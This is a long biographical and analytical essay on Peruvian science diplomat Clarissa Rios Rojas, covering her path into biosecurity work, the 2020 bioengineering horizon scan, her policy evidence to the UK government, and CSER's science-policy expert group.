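# Clarissa Rios Rojas on biosecurity, emerging technology risks and science diplomacy

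## Her path from molecular biology to arms control

Clarissa Rios Rojas (born 1984) is a Peruvian molecular biologist who works for the United Nations on the treaty that bans biological weapons. She finished her doctorate in Australia in 2017, was advising a government agency in Peru by the end of that year, and in March 2020 joined a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity as a whole. Her work there and at the UN concerns how, and from whom, governments learn about dangers from new biology. She wrote most of her publications with co-authors, in one case more than thirty, so few of the findings are hers alone.

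That work often uses the terms biosecurity and dual use. Biosecurity means measures to prevent, detect and respond to harm from biological agents, especially deliberate misuse. Biosafety covers accidents, such as a laboratory leak. Dual use describes knowledge, materials or tools that serve peaceful ends but could also do harm. For example, a method for building a virus from its genetic sequence is useful to vaccine developers, but it would also be useful to anyone trying to recreate an eradicated disease. Banning the method to prevent misuse would also keep vaccine developers from using it.

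The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), adopted in 1972 and in force since 1975, addresses this difficulty by restricting biological agents according to their purpose. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Medical and protective research remains legal. Keeping the treaty up to date with advances in biology requires scientific advice. Science diplomacy is the use of scientific advice and cooperation in relations between states, and Rios Rojas calls herself a science diplomat.

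### From the laboratory to government

Rios Rojas earned her first degree, in biology with genetics and biotechnology, at the Universidad Nacional Mayor de San Marcos in Peru, and a master's in biomedicine and neuroscience at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Clarissa Rios Rojas*, a Cambridge biography. Between the two degrees, she told Cessou (2020) in *ADEL Portrait*, a scholarship took her to Turku in Finland for a year, and a laboratory there then hired her for another. After Sweden she worked in Germany for Evotec, a company looking for drugs against neurodegenerative disease. There she became interested in the sex chromosomes, and her search for a leading laboratory on the subject led her to Brisbane. She received her PhD from the University of Queensland in June 2017.

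By then she had already begun to look outside science. In 2016 she attended the Atlantic Dialogues Emerging Leaders programme in Marrakesh, run by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. She described it to Cessou as "my first step out of science", and she then went to conferences on science diplomacy.

Her first government job was at OEFA, the environmental assessment and enforcement agency of Peru's environment ministry, where she was working in 2017. Her task was to involve citizens, particularly women, in the agency's environmental monitoring, according to the World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Jazmin Rios Rojas* (2017).

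Gene editing brought her back to biology. In 2018 news broke that a researcher in China had produced the first gene-edited babies, altering embryos in a way that the children could pass on to their descendants. Rios Rojas told Cessou that she came to see some emerging technologies as a threat, that this case raised "huge ethical questions", and that it led her to look for a place that combined science with policy advice. She had been working for a ministry the year before, so the case explains her choice of subject better than her move away from laboratory research. By July 2019 the World Economic Forum had published her article on how cheap genomics had put the human genome within reach of ordinary people, including do-it-yourself biologists and customers of personal gene-testing firms.

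Between OEFA and Cambridge she worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which trains officials and hosts discussion on international security. GCSP's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), from the period before she moved to Cambridge, lists arms proliferation, transformative technologies, strategic anticipation and global risk alongside older subjects such as peace operations. The first of the year's five "top impacts" is a training course for leaders of outbreak response. In May 2021, after she had left, GCSP launched a scheme aimed at the gap she works on. GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* offers two-year fellowships to four specialists in emerging technologies, including one in synthetic biology, the design and building of organisms or biological parts with functions not found in nature.

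The dated biographies indicate that she worked at GCSP before Cambridge, although some accounts of her career put it after. Cessou's profile of June 2020 already lists GCSP as past experience, and CSER's *Meet the Researcher*, from October 2020, gives the same order. A second period in Geneva would reconcile the two versions, but the Global Young Academy's *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, a biography from her time at the UN, does not mention one.

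### Ekpa'palek

In 2015, while in Brisbane, Rios Rojas founded Ekpa'palek, a non-profit that gives Latin American students and young professionals free online mentoring. The name means "teaching a child to take their first steps" in Shiwilu, an Indigenous language of the Peruvian Amazon. She explained the name in a 2018 article for the journal *Nature*. GoFundMe's *Unlocking Latin-American professional talent* (2018), an appeal for donations, quotes the article at length.

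Her argument there starts from a 2017 report in which the World Bank found that only half of Latin Americans aged 25 to 29 who had ever enrolled in higher education had finished a degree. The Bank attributed this partly to a lack of mentoring, tutoring and counselling. Rios Rojas wrote that rich countries have good mentoring schemes, but that most take only students who already live there, and that they usually operate in English. Students can search Ekpa'palek's site for a mentor by field, language, country or skill. They can talk to the mentor once or stay in touch. At the end of 2018 the site operated in Spanish and Quechua and had about 40 mentors, nearly all originally from Latin America. The 174 people who had taken part asked for help with their CVs and English, or about subjects their own countries did not teach, and some asked which countries were most welcoming to gay people.

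A separate programme sends professional women into secondary schools to give talks and workshops. Its principle, as Rios Rojas put it in World Pulse's *A project for women empowerment in Latin America* (2019), is that girls cannot become what they cannot see.

The World Economic Forum's *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, a biography from her Cambridge years, adds English and Portuguese to the languages and raises the number of people helped to more than 400. These figures count participants. Some of the early ones went on to study or take internships at top universities in the Americas, but the figures cannot show whether they would have got there without a mentor. The organisation was tiny. In 2018 donors gave it 63 euros, which went towards the website. Rios Rojas wrote that online mentoring can soften the brain drain because emigrants send back knowledge and connections even when they do not return.

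### Cambridge and the study of global risk

Rios Rojas told Cessou that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge brings together "philosophers, astronomers, lawyers, economists, and educators". They study events that could decimate humanity and leave it little chance of recovery, such as nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic. She said her role there was to "be the bridge between research and policy makers", which meant looking for new policies and an international framework for governments to manage extreme risks. She took up the post as Covid-19 spread. She saw the pandemic as a perfect example of why policies had to change in advance, since its effects "snowballed" from health systems into food security, trade, tourism and air travel.

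At CSER she worked first on a project called Public Policy for Global Risk and later on A Science of Global Risk. She contributed to a group survey of coming issues in bioengineering and led an expert group on how researchers and governments might work together on catastrophic risks. Outside Cambridge she advised the OECD on global catastrophic risks, the UN's disaster-reduction office on its research agenda, and the UK parliament on a bill about future generations, according to the contributor notes in Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*. It is harder to establish how much of her advice these bodies took. According to the same notes, she also mentored scientists from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania) in a programme of the BWC, which gave her experience with the treaty before she went to work on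 it.

*The Era of Global Risk* is the fullest statement of the outlook she worked within. She edited it with the philosopher SJ Beard, the engineer Catherine Richards and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER. It came out in August 2023, in print and free online. The four editors wrote the introduction. Beard also co-wrote two of the ten chapters, and other people wrote the rest. Researchers with ties to CSER wrote most of the chapters.

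In the introduction, Beard and colleagues sort risks by severity. They define a global catastrophic risk as one that involves at least one of the following: a sudden disaster that governments and companies together could not control, significant harm on a global scale, or the failure of systems on which the whole world depends. Researchers disagree about how much harm is enough. The editors cite a report that sets the threshold at the loss of 10% of the world's population and a paper that sets it at 25%, while a chapter of their own book uses one million deaths. With eight billion people alive, these thresholds range from one million to two billion deaths. Covid-19 exceeds the lowest threshold but falls far short of the other two, so whether the world has recently lived through a global catastrophe depends heavily on the definition.

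Existential risks are the worst cases. The usual definition covers human extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development, meaning a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The editors point out that the second part of the definition rests on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and suggest it might be best to treat extinction as its own category.

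The introduction says little about why anyone should care about these risks. The editors mention that moral philosophers of several schools find a duty to reduce them, then set the question aside because most people, given the choice, would want protection. That is surely true, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend on an unlikely disaster when likelier ones also need money. The editors also write that psychologists have shown people to be systematically biased towards ignoring these risks. Their only reference is a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who applied other people's experiments to the subject.

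Surveys by the World Economic Forum show what worries leaders at a given moment. The editors trace a shift in these surveys between 2006 and 2022, from outside threats such as terrorism and influenza towards dangers that societies create for themselves through poor governance and short-term thinking. They write that CSER aims to work out which risks should worry decision-makers more. They want an open, creative approach to this work that draws on many disciplines, and they use the first five chapters to make the case for it.

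One of these, by Sabin Roman, reviews models of how societies collapse and concludes that an external shock never explains a collapse by itself, because something inside the society had first made it vulnerable. Natalie Jones makes a similar argument about politics, that researchers who look only for careless laboratories or malicious individuals will miss the unjust systems that produce risk. Lalitha Sundaram argues that scientists' habits and self-governance shape technology as much as regulation from above does, which gives reformers more places to intervene. Sheri Wells-Jensen and Beard want the researchers to include disabled people and other marginalised groups, since they have the most practice in adapting to a world that does not meet their needs.

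If these authors are right, involving a wider range of people in the study of catastrophe is fairer and also produces better answers. The book is an awkward example, because it argues for breadth but comes largely from one centre at one English university. The editors concede that their coverage is far from comprehensive, and they warn that this small field has begun to split between people who work on environmental risks and people who work on technological ones.

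Kelsey Lane Warmbrod, Kobi Leins and Nancy Connell wrote the chapter closest to Rios Rojas's later job. They contrast the speed of genomics, synthetic biology and AI-assisted research with the slow pace of the rules, which still rely on a convention from the 1970s. They call for robust risk assessment and stronger requirements for consent to research, including consent by whole communities.

### The United Nations post

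In an undated statement on CSER's site, written while she was at Cambridge, Rios Rojas said she hoped to join an organisation working on AI strategy, policy and ethics. She instead joined an arms-control office, the BWC's Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The contributor notes of August 2023 still list her at CSER, but she was a Political Affairs Officer at the ISU by 20 November 2024, the date on her slides, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Rios Rojas, 2024).

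The ISU is part of the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty's members created it at their 2006 review conference and numbered 187 in 2024, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024). The Policy Center for the New South's *Clarissa Rios Rojas* credits her with helping to shape multilateral negotiations and to bring new bioscience, including AI-enabled biology, into the treaty's discussions. "Shape" somewhat overstates the role, because the unit's officers prepare meetings, brief delegations and find speakers, while the member states make the decisions.

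She still held the post in the second half of 2026. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) names her in the secretariat of the group's tenth session as the contact for side events, the informal briefings held around the official meetings. UNODA also lists her, under the ISU's name, as a speaker at a side event on 17 August 2026 that simulated, for diplomats, an outbreak AI had helped to cause.

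## Spotting risks from new biology early

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments and research funders use it to decide early what to study or regulate. Rios Rojas took part in a scan of bioengineering, which applies engineering ideas and techniques to living systems. The field includes synthetic biology, brain implants and pig organs for transplant.

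Cambridge researchers had already scanned the field once. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues reported how 27 participants from the UK and the US cut 70 issues to 20. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), Kemp, Adam and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents. They say the participants came from 13 countries but list 14.

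Rios Rojas is one of the 36 authors. Her listed contributions are investigation, methodology, and drafting and revising the text. Luke Kemp and William Sutherland conceived the study. She also sat on the small panel that recruited the participants. She did this before she joined CSER, since the workshop took place in October 2019. She may have missed the workshop, since nobody from Peru attended, but the authors do not say which country they counted her under.

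### How the experts chose twenty issues

The procedure is called "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", or IDEA. It is a recent version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, hear what others think and then judge again.

Each participant submitted two to five issues that were meant to be new, plausible, important and similar in scope. Broad topics tend to score well because they include many narrower ones, but they are usually already well known and too vague to inform decisions. In an earlier example from Wintle and colleagues, dual-use research as a whole was too broad, a single meeting about it was too narrow, and a rule change for one type of experiment was about right. After merging duplicates, the organisers of the 2020 scan had 83 issues.

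Participants then had about three weeks to give every issue a different score between 0 and 1,000, based on its plausibility, novelty and impact together. They also noted whether they had heard of each issue before. Because some people spread their scores more widely than others, the organisers standardised the scores. They subtracted the participant's average from each score, then divided the result by the participant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If a participant's average is 500, a score of 700 becomes 2 with a standard deviation of 100, or 1 with a standard deviation of 200. The organisers merged eight issues into four in response to participants' comments, which left 79. The 41 with the highest average standardised scores went forward.

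Twenty-five of the 38 participants met in Cambridge to discuss the issues. At least two people had researched each issue beforehand in the role of "cynic". The group spent about ten minutes on each, and whoever had proposed it kept quiet until three others had spoken. The participants didn't have to agree, and they scored each issue again anonymously. The top 20 became the final list.

The top 20 issues had similar scores, so the authors left them unranked to avoid false precision. They grouped the issues by when they expected each to matter most. Five were in the group for the next five years, including the regulation of DNA databases, and nine were in the group for five to ten years, including edible vaccines grown in plants. The six more distant issues included the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry.

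### Protein design as a test case

One of the five near-term issues was the design of proteins for a chosen function. Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and a protein's function depends largely on its shape. Designing new ones had been slow. Kemp and colleagues give the example of therapies that direct a patient's immune cells against tumours, which took decades of trial and revision to reach approval.

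The proposal focused on machine learning's much improved ability to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which might make it practical to design proteins for a chosen function. Protein engineering as a whole would have been too broad to submit. The proposal survived the first round of scoring, which removed 38 issues, and then the workshop and second round, which removed another 21. The authors expected industrial catalysts for any desired organic reaction and treatments that act only on malfunctioning tissue. They also expected the risk of deliberate misuse to grow as the field did.

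The expectation of rapid progress has held up well. By June 2023 AlphaFold, an AI system from the London company DeepMind, could predict a protein's shape in minutes, and its free database held over 200 million structures, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023). Predicting shapes differs from designing proteins, but it helps designers check whether a new protein will fold as they intend. In October 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) cited a company, Solugen, that was developing enzyme-based processes to replace petrochemicals. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July 2026, records that a Cambridge team had developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses. None of these examples shows that researchers can make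 a catalyst for any reaction they choose, but five years was a reasonable estimate for the field as a whole.

Progress on safeguards was slower. In July 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, was still calling on governments, industry and researchers to develop governance and technical guardrails for AI in biology (NTI, 2025).

Cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order online, were also on the near-term list. The scan raised the concern that such a laboratory may not ask why a customer wants an experiment. By 2026 the UK government also considered cloud laboratories a security concern, though mainly because someone might tamper with their data or hardware.

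The scan gave less advance warning than its dates suggest. The improvements in machine learning that Kemp and colleagues cited were already in print by 2019, and on average 69% of participants had already heard of the issues on the final list. The exercise mostly collected what specialists knew and passed it on to people outside the field.

### Three scenarios for general readers

In December 2020, Kemp and Rios Rojas (2020) turned the list into stories in *3 scenarios for how bioengineering could change our world in 10 years*, an article for the World Economic Forum. One story is set within five years, one within ten and one later.

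In the nearest scenario, robotic laboratories produce drought-tolerant crops whose effects on ecosystems nobody has fully studied. Billionaires fund protein engineering, and the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons adds some of the new proteins to its list because they are so lethal. Within ten years, people take edible vaccines, and small producers sell insulin for less than the big drug companies do. Some governments have made everyone hand over their genetic data, hackers have sold the records of millions of people, and companies use these records in hiring. In the most distant scenario, bio-based materials are replacing plastic, and 34 countries put a price on nitrogen. Plants that absorb more carbon also exist, but false news and political unrest have made people afraid of them, and the plants do not win approval.

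The stories are easier to remember than the list, and they show how separate issues might combine. They also contain details that no expert scored, such as the 34 countries. More seriously, the article says the experts voted for the "most impactful" issues. In the scan, novelty and plausibility also counted, so a large but familiar danger could rank below a smaller new one. Someone who read only the article, or the comic that came with it, could easily mistake the list for the twenty biggest issues in bioengineering.

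### How far the method can be trusted

A high score shows that a particular group thought an issue worth attention at a particular time, but it is not a probability. Because one number covers three qualities, readers cannot tell whether the group found an issue likely or merely new. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the qualities separately and asking participants how uncertain they were. They decided against both, partly to spare participants work and partly because experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. That is a fair reason to distrust such estimates, but without them every score in the published list looks equally certain.

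The choice of experts matters a great deal. Half of the 38 experts had not taken part in 2017, and the new list of issues differed substantially from the old one. The authors attribute the difference to new participants, events since 2017 and a wider definition of bioengineering. The wider definition explains little, since by their own account only two of the 20 issues would have fallen outside the old definition. They cannot separate the effect of the new participants from the effect of events.

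Individual participants can have a large effect on a scan's results. In the 2020 scan, the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, making up a fifth of it, whereas two ordinary participants could expect to contribute about one between them.

Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first scoring, before discussion. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed people's views. It probably did, but 13 participants missed the second vote, so some of the change may be due to their absence. The absences left the workshop with no one from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia, in a group that already came mostly from rich countries.

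The authors acknowledge that bias and say that industry, communities and policymakers had too small a part. Kemp also led a related exercise that did include people from industry and government. Its 41 participants cut 450 questions about UK biosecurity to 80, according to the *Phys.org* article *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021).

Nobody involved in the 2020 scan had systematically checked the 2017 list against events. When the journal's reviewers asked which of the earlier issues had come about, the authors replied that a full answer would need its own method and a separate article, and gave examples instead. The 2017 list had placed human genome editing within five years, and the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018. (The journal article gives 2019. *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, its reprint as a book chapter (Kemp,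 Adam and colleagues, 2024), corrects the date.) The list also included better photosynthesis in crops, and in 2018 researchers reported engineered plants that grew about 20% more biomass in the field.

In another case, the 2017 participants picked the right subject but misjudged the timing. They put "platform technologies" for pandemics, systems that developers can adapt quickly to a new disease, more than ten years away. Three years later, developers were building Covid-19 vaccines on platforms from work on influenza, SARS and Ebola. A health ministry that planned by the participants' timetable would have started far too late. A proper test would count such errors, along with important developments that nobody listed.

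Critics have argued since the 1970s that Delphi exercises lend unjustified confidence to mere opinion. Kemp and colleagues answer that expert judgement is warranted where data are lacking, and that structured methods improve it. They cite a review that found 14 of 18 predictions accurate in a long-running Delphi study of the health sector, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. This evidence concerns forecasts that could later be judged right or wrong, but most entries in a horizon scan are vaguer. Wintle and colleagues sorted their issues by "relevance", which they call a subjective and fuzzy measure.

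The better defence of these scans is that they can help set research priorities. Wintle and colleagues report that similar scans of Antarctic science helped to guide national investment, and that a UK research council drew on conservation scans in its planning. A list used this way only has to identify subjects worth studying, and the bioengineering scans seem good enough for that, though their dates deserve much less trust.

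### Evidence to the UK government

Horizon scans do not cover what a government should do about the issues they identify. In February 2022 the UK began revising its 2018 biosecurity strategy and asked for outside views in the Cabinet Office's *Biological Security Strategy Call for evidence* (2022). Rios Rojas signed two of the replies.

Rios Rojas wrote *Synthetic Biology Policy Recommendations* with Sutherland and Silviu Petrovan, both from a biosecurity research group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. The paper begins with a long list of benefits. Engineered microbes could detect disease or clean up pollution, and tiny devices built from DNA could carry drugs to the right part of the body. Gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows, could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Engineered organisms could also produce fuel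 without taking up cropland.

They describe mostly ecological and social risks. They mention biological weapons briefly but give more space to the chance that an engineered organism becomes a pest, that removing a common species disrupts the food chain, or that talk of reviving extinct animals distracts politicians from why species are disappearing. A shift to biological raw materials could also upset the economies of poor tropical countries that might supply them.

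They first recommend that research proposals include a way to stop the organism from surviving outside the laboratory, such as a "kill switch" triggered by a chemical, or dependence on a particular nutrient. They also want governments to fund research into whether synthetic organisms can survive in the wild and how fast they evolve. Evolution matters for containment because an organism that lost its kill switch through mutation would outlive the rest. Built-in containment helps against accidents but offers little protection from someone who intends harm, because that person can leave it out.

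They advise the government to find out which existing rules already cover synthetic biology before it writes new ones, with help from a panel of natural and social scientists. They recommend that any release proceed in small steps, under close monitoring and with a plan for leaks. Foresight should include indirect effects. If a gene drive removes one dangerous species, for example, another may take its place, or the drive may spread to a neighbouring country. They also want the public to take part early, including in monitoring, to avoid the distrust that met genetically modified crops.

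The other reply, *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together* by Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, is about biology that people practise outside universities and companies. Most of its eight authors were members of the Global Young Academy, an international body of early-career researchers. Rios Rojas was one of two corresponding authors and, according to the academy, had helped to organise a session on the subject at the 2019 World Science Forum. The paper counts more than 160 active do-it-yourself biology groups worldwide and credits the movement with cheap laboratory equipment and quick work on Covid-19 tests.

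They also found that only Germany and Australia had taken specific action to regulate it. In Germany, genetic engineering outside certified premises can bring a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison. Elsewhere the groups largely regulate themselves. Many do so carefully, but the authors point to home gene-editing kits contaminated with drug-resistant bacteria and to people who injected themselves with their own Covid-19 vaccines. They propose government licences, compulsory training in safety and ethics, a public register of projects and an international code of conduct.

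*Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), by others at her own centre, CSER, instead emphasises the finding that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much self-regulation and oversight already exists. Zulkefli and colleagues describe that oversight but do not estimate how often it fails, so it is hard to judge whether licences would be worth the burden on small volunteer groups.

The government published its new strategy in June 2023. It overlaps with the synthetic biology evidence on foresight, as the government promised a yearly forecast of how long-term trends will affect biosecurity, with a public version where possible. The strategy also makes "responsible innovation" a national aim. The two are less similar on monitoring. Rios Rojas and colleagues had asked for close supervision of engineered organisms, whereas the strategy's Biothreats Radar, which 14 government departments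 and agencies were using by July 2026, tracks outbreaks and other threats. The government planned a campaign to raise public awareness of biological risks, which is much less than giving the public a part in decisions. The strategy's summary of commitments does not include built-in containment or licences for amateur biologists.

Even the overlaps are poor evidence of influence, because foresight and responsible innovation were common ideas in the field and there were many replies. *UK biological security strategy* (2022), by the law firm Freshfields, puts the number at 118. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, responded to the government's strategy by asking for measurable targets, clear regulatory standards and a way to bring in more diverse expertise. By July 2026 an outside panel was advising the government on responsible innovation and contributing to its horizon scanning.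 Ministers were still working out options for new law, including on the dual-use risks of AI in biology.

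## Bringing research to governments and widening who takes part

The UK government had asked for evidence on biosecurity, but nobody asks for it on most catastrophic risks, so researchers have to find the officials who might use their work. Rios Rojas wrote a guide for these researchers with two CSER colleagues, Catherine Richards and Catherine Rhodes. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (2021) explains how they can approach governments, companies and civil society. At the online launch in June 2021, Rios Rojas said one of its aims was to "debunk myths about policy work", according to CSaP, the Cambridge policy centre that co-hosted the event. One myth is that researchers should contact policymakers only after publishing.

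The evidence came from CSER's own experience. The authors surveyed nine of its experts and interviewed six. They also interviewed two other CSER affiliates, a policymaker and a science-policy broker, whose job is to put researchers in touch with officials. A focus group of 26 CSER experts then spent two hours on the guide.

The guide is built around six successful cases, and the interviewers asked people why their efforts had worked. Without failures for comparison, readers can't tell which steps helped. For example, two of the cases recommend a database of key people to contact, but researchers whose efforts failed may have kept one too.

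Much of the advice is still sensible. Researchers should ask policymakers what they need to know before designing a study, and include the cost of policy work in the grant application. They should build relationships with a few members of parliament instead of many, and test their recommendations on former officials. Anyone asking for more money for one thing could also suggest where to spend less.

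Rios Rojas and colleagues note that many audiences like quantitative data, and their checklist for researchers covers whether the work includes estimated probabilities and whether it should. They advise researchers who present a probability to make sure policymakers understand it, to avoid a backlash. If the probability is an estimate, researchers should say so clearly, so that officials do not mistake it for the result of quantitative analysis.

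Suppose a minister hears that an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century. If that figure is the average of ten experts' guesses, another ten experts might produce 0.5% or 5%. A flood risk calculated from a century of river records is much more reliable, but both are given as percentages. The guide offers no model wording for such estimates, and no advice for a researcher when a minister insists on a number and nobody has a good one.

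Other items on the checklist are hard to reconcile with this caution. One is whether researchers have shown politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes, and another is whether their narratives make "emotional appeals". These are closer to campaigning than to scientific advice. The authors recommend that CSER work out how "science advocacy" differs from "lobbying" and when it would want to do either. In a summary for the UK's national assessment of university research, CSER had already credited its "research and lobbying activity" with drawing attention to existential risk.

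### How academics approached the Biological Weapons Convention

One of the six cases concerns the Biological Weapons Convention. The academics first looked for a weakness in the treaty's negotiations and chose topics relevant to it. They then worked with an expert on the process to find out what they could realistically achieve. Next, they talked to the people involved to learn what each expected and to gain their trust.

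They held a workshop only after that. Each participant spoke for five minutes under the Chatham House rule. It lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so diplomats can speak more frankly. The academics wrote a report of the workshop, drafted versions for different audiences and submitted it to the BWC for circulation. They could also reuse it in academic and media articles. According to the guide, an expert on bioweapons should offer advice around July, since the treaty's members meet every December.

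The case ends there, and the authors do not identify the weakness or report whether any state changed its position. It shows how to get a document to delegates but not whether doing so helps. The case on a parliamentary bill likewise ends when the bill goes before Parliament.

CSER does not seem to have followed up its policy work systematically. The authors recommend adding a column for the latest status or final outcome to the spreadsheet where staff logged this work. They leave open whether the centre should concentrate on a few policy processes and understand them well, or join as many as possible and learn from the results. The second option would make little sense without a record of outcomes.

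### An expert group on catastrophic risk

*Pathways* is mainly for individual researchers. From 2021 to 2023, Rios Rojas led an attempt to build a science-policy interface, a standing arrangement through which researchers and policymakers share knowledge and develop recommendations together. *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023), a report with eleven authors, is the group's own account. CSER also published it in Spanish as *Construcción de una interfaz ciencia-política para abordar la Gobernanza Global*.

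Any scientist who advises a government faces some obstacles. For instance, researchers want to understand a problem, while officials have to act on it. Rios Rojas and colleagues argue that advising on catastrophic risk is harder still. The field is young and changing fast, so it cannot offer the well-tested conclusions that policymakers usually want. Governments have not asked for the research because these risks are not on their agendas, so researchers must first persuade them that the subject matters. Governments also struggle to manage ordinary risks, which compete for the same attention and money.

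The authors respond to the first difficulty by stressing how critical the risks are, which in their view justifies more research that policymakers can use. This is slightly circular, because a young field has yet to establish how critical the risks are. They may also overstate the lack of demand. Their report cites *Our Common Agenda*, in which the UN Secretary-General called in September 2021 for better management of catastrophic and existential risks. However, most of the interest they describe came from international bodies, while national governments control most of the money.

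The Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant ran from March 2020 to February 2023. CSER spent the first stage on publicity and partnerships. Between February and April 2021 it asked 20 people from universities, governments and other organisations what needed to change, and used their answers to decide whom to invite. The group formed that July and in October held a two-day online workshop, which CSER designed with the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that promotes concern within the UN for the long-term future.

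Five monthly meetings followed, from January to May 2022. Members discussed a database of policy ideas, plans for a UN summit on the future and a proposed scientific advisory body for the BWC. Rios Rojas was still recruiting that May, when she spoke at a conference of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's *Building a science-policy interface to tackle the global governance* describes her talk as "a direct invitation to participants" to join. CSER surveyed the members in July, and 15 of the 31 came to Cambridge in October for a second workshop, with five guests. The last stage was to write and circulate the report.

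CSER says colleagues from more than 30 organisations produced the report together. The membership list names 23, so the higher figure probably includes the people consulted at the start and the workshop guests. CSER also credits the group with raising awareness of catastrophic risks outside universities, building trust between its academic and policy members, and identifying where research and policy could improve. It says the group was also able to "amplify the views from the Global South".

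The most concrete result is a draft proposal for a chief risk officer in the UN Secretary-General's office. The officer would devote 80% of the job to preventing global catastrophes and 20% to limiting the damage, and could run an alarm system to track the risks. Prevention gets the larger share because some catastrophes might unfold too fast for any response to be enough, though the report does not explain the exact split. The report suggests asking states such as Finland and South Africa to champion the idea before it goes to a UN advisory board.

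### The case for wider participation

In May 2021 Rios Rojas made a statement to a UN meeting, which she presented as her centre's research rather than her own findings. She encouraged all nations to set up offices that study future risks from technology, and asked governments to monitor how new technologies affect biodiversity. She called global injustice and inequality "drivers of extreme risk" because they worsen hazards such as climate change and conflict, and leave societies more vulnerable and less able to respond. She therefore argued that any assessment of technological threats should include the social sciences.

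A formula in the expert group's report helps to explain this:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A virus might infect the same number of people in two cities but be twice as likely to kill them in one, because many people there cannot afford a doctor. Hazard and exposure are the same in both cities, but that city's vulnerability is twice as high, and so is its risk. A team made up only of virologists could easily miss this difference. The formula can guide thinking about a global catastrophe, but nobody can use it to calculate the risk, because vulnerability on that scale has no agreed unit.

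This is a good reason to study inequality, but it doesn't show that the researchers must come from more countries, since a sociologist in Cambridge could do the work. Her writing on language gives a better reason to widen who takes part. Amano, Rios Rojas and colleagues argue in *Ten tips for overcoming language barriers in science* (2021) that relying on English makes knowledge in other languages inaccessible and keeps decision-makers from using science. A researcher who reads only English may miss a local study that would change the conclusion, and an official who doesn't read English may never see the result.

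*Overcoming language barriers in science* (2021), from Tatsuya Amano's university, the University of Queensland, sets out their advice. They advise researchers to publish summaries in several languages and to search the literature in more than one, or give a reason if they cannot. Journals, they say, should judge the science separately from the fluency of the English. They warn that inviting people with different first languages is often not enough, because native speakers are still more likely to be heard, and they suggest offering support such as interpreters.

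All five authors are non-native speakers of English and draw partly on their own experience. Amano also led a later survey of 908 environmental researchers, *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023), which supports their account of the problem. In the survey, non-native speakers, especially those early in their careers, put more effort into reading, writing and presenting in English, and the language barrier kept some away from international conferences. The survey did not test whether the ten tips reduce these burdens.

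CSER followed the advice on translation, but with little effort. It used an online translation program to produce the Spanish version of the expert group's report. Apparently nobody checked the result, because the program also translated people's surnames, including SJ Beard's, which appears as the Spanish word for a beard.

Rios Rojas also tried fiction. *New Narratives in Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Rios Rojas and colleagues, 2022) collects poems and stories that they had shown to the expert group that October. In a story by Xiaolei Zhang, the United States refuses a visa to a Chinese scientist who designs vaccines for an American company, after an official asks about his university and his membership of a communist youth league. The story shows the harm in excluding people, since the response to a catastrophe might well depend on someone like him. In one poem, Beard warns that the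 endings most worth fearing may be slow failures of the systems people rely on, without any explosion. The collection was meant for a wider audience, but its four authors were all researchers working in or near Cambridge.

Rios Rojas was also concerned with early-career researchers. She belonged to the Global Young Academy and, according to CSER, wrote a paper with 23 others on how scientific organisations could help young researchers through the losses of the pandemic. Like Ekpa'palek, her mentoring scheme, this work is only indirectly connected to catastrophic risk, but scientists who have to leave research early will not be on expert panels later.

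In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) go further, calling for a more diverse field and for democratising its policy recommendations. Rios Rojas's expert group brought in a wider range of professionals, but every member was an academic or worked in policy, and the public had no part in it.

### Who belonged to the expert group

Rios Rojas and colleagues list each participant's region in a table, so readers can check how geographically diverse the group was. The table includes the Middle East under Asia.

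| Region | Consulted in 2021 | Group members | At the October 2022 workshop, with guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| North America | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Oceania | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| South America | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Central America | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asia | 2 | 5 | 4 |
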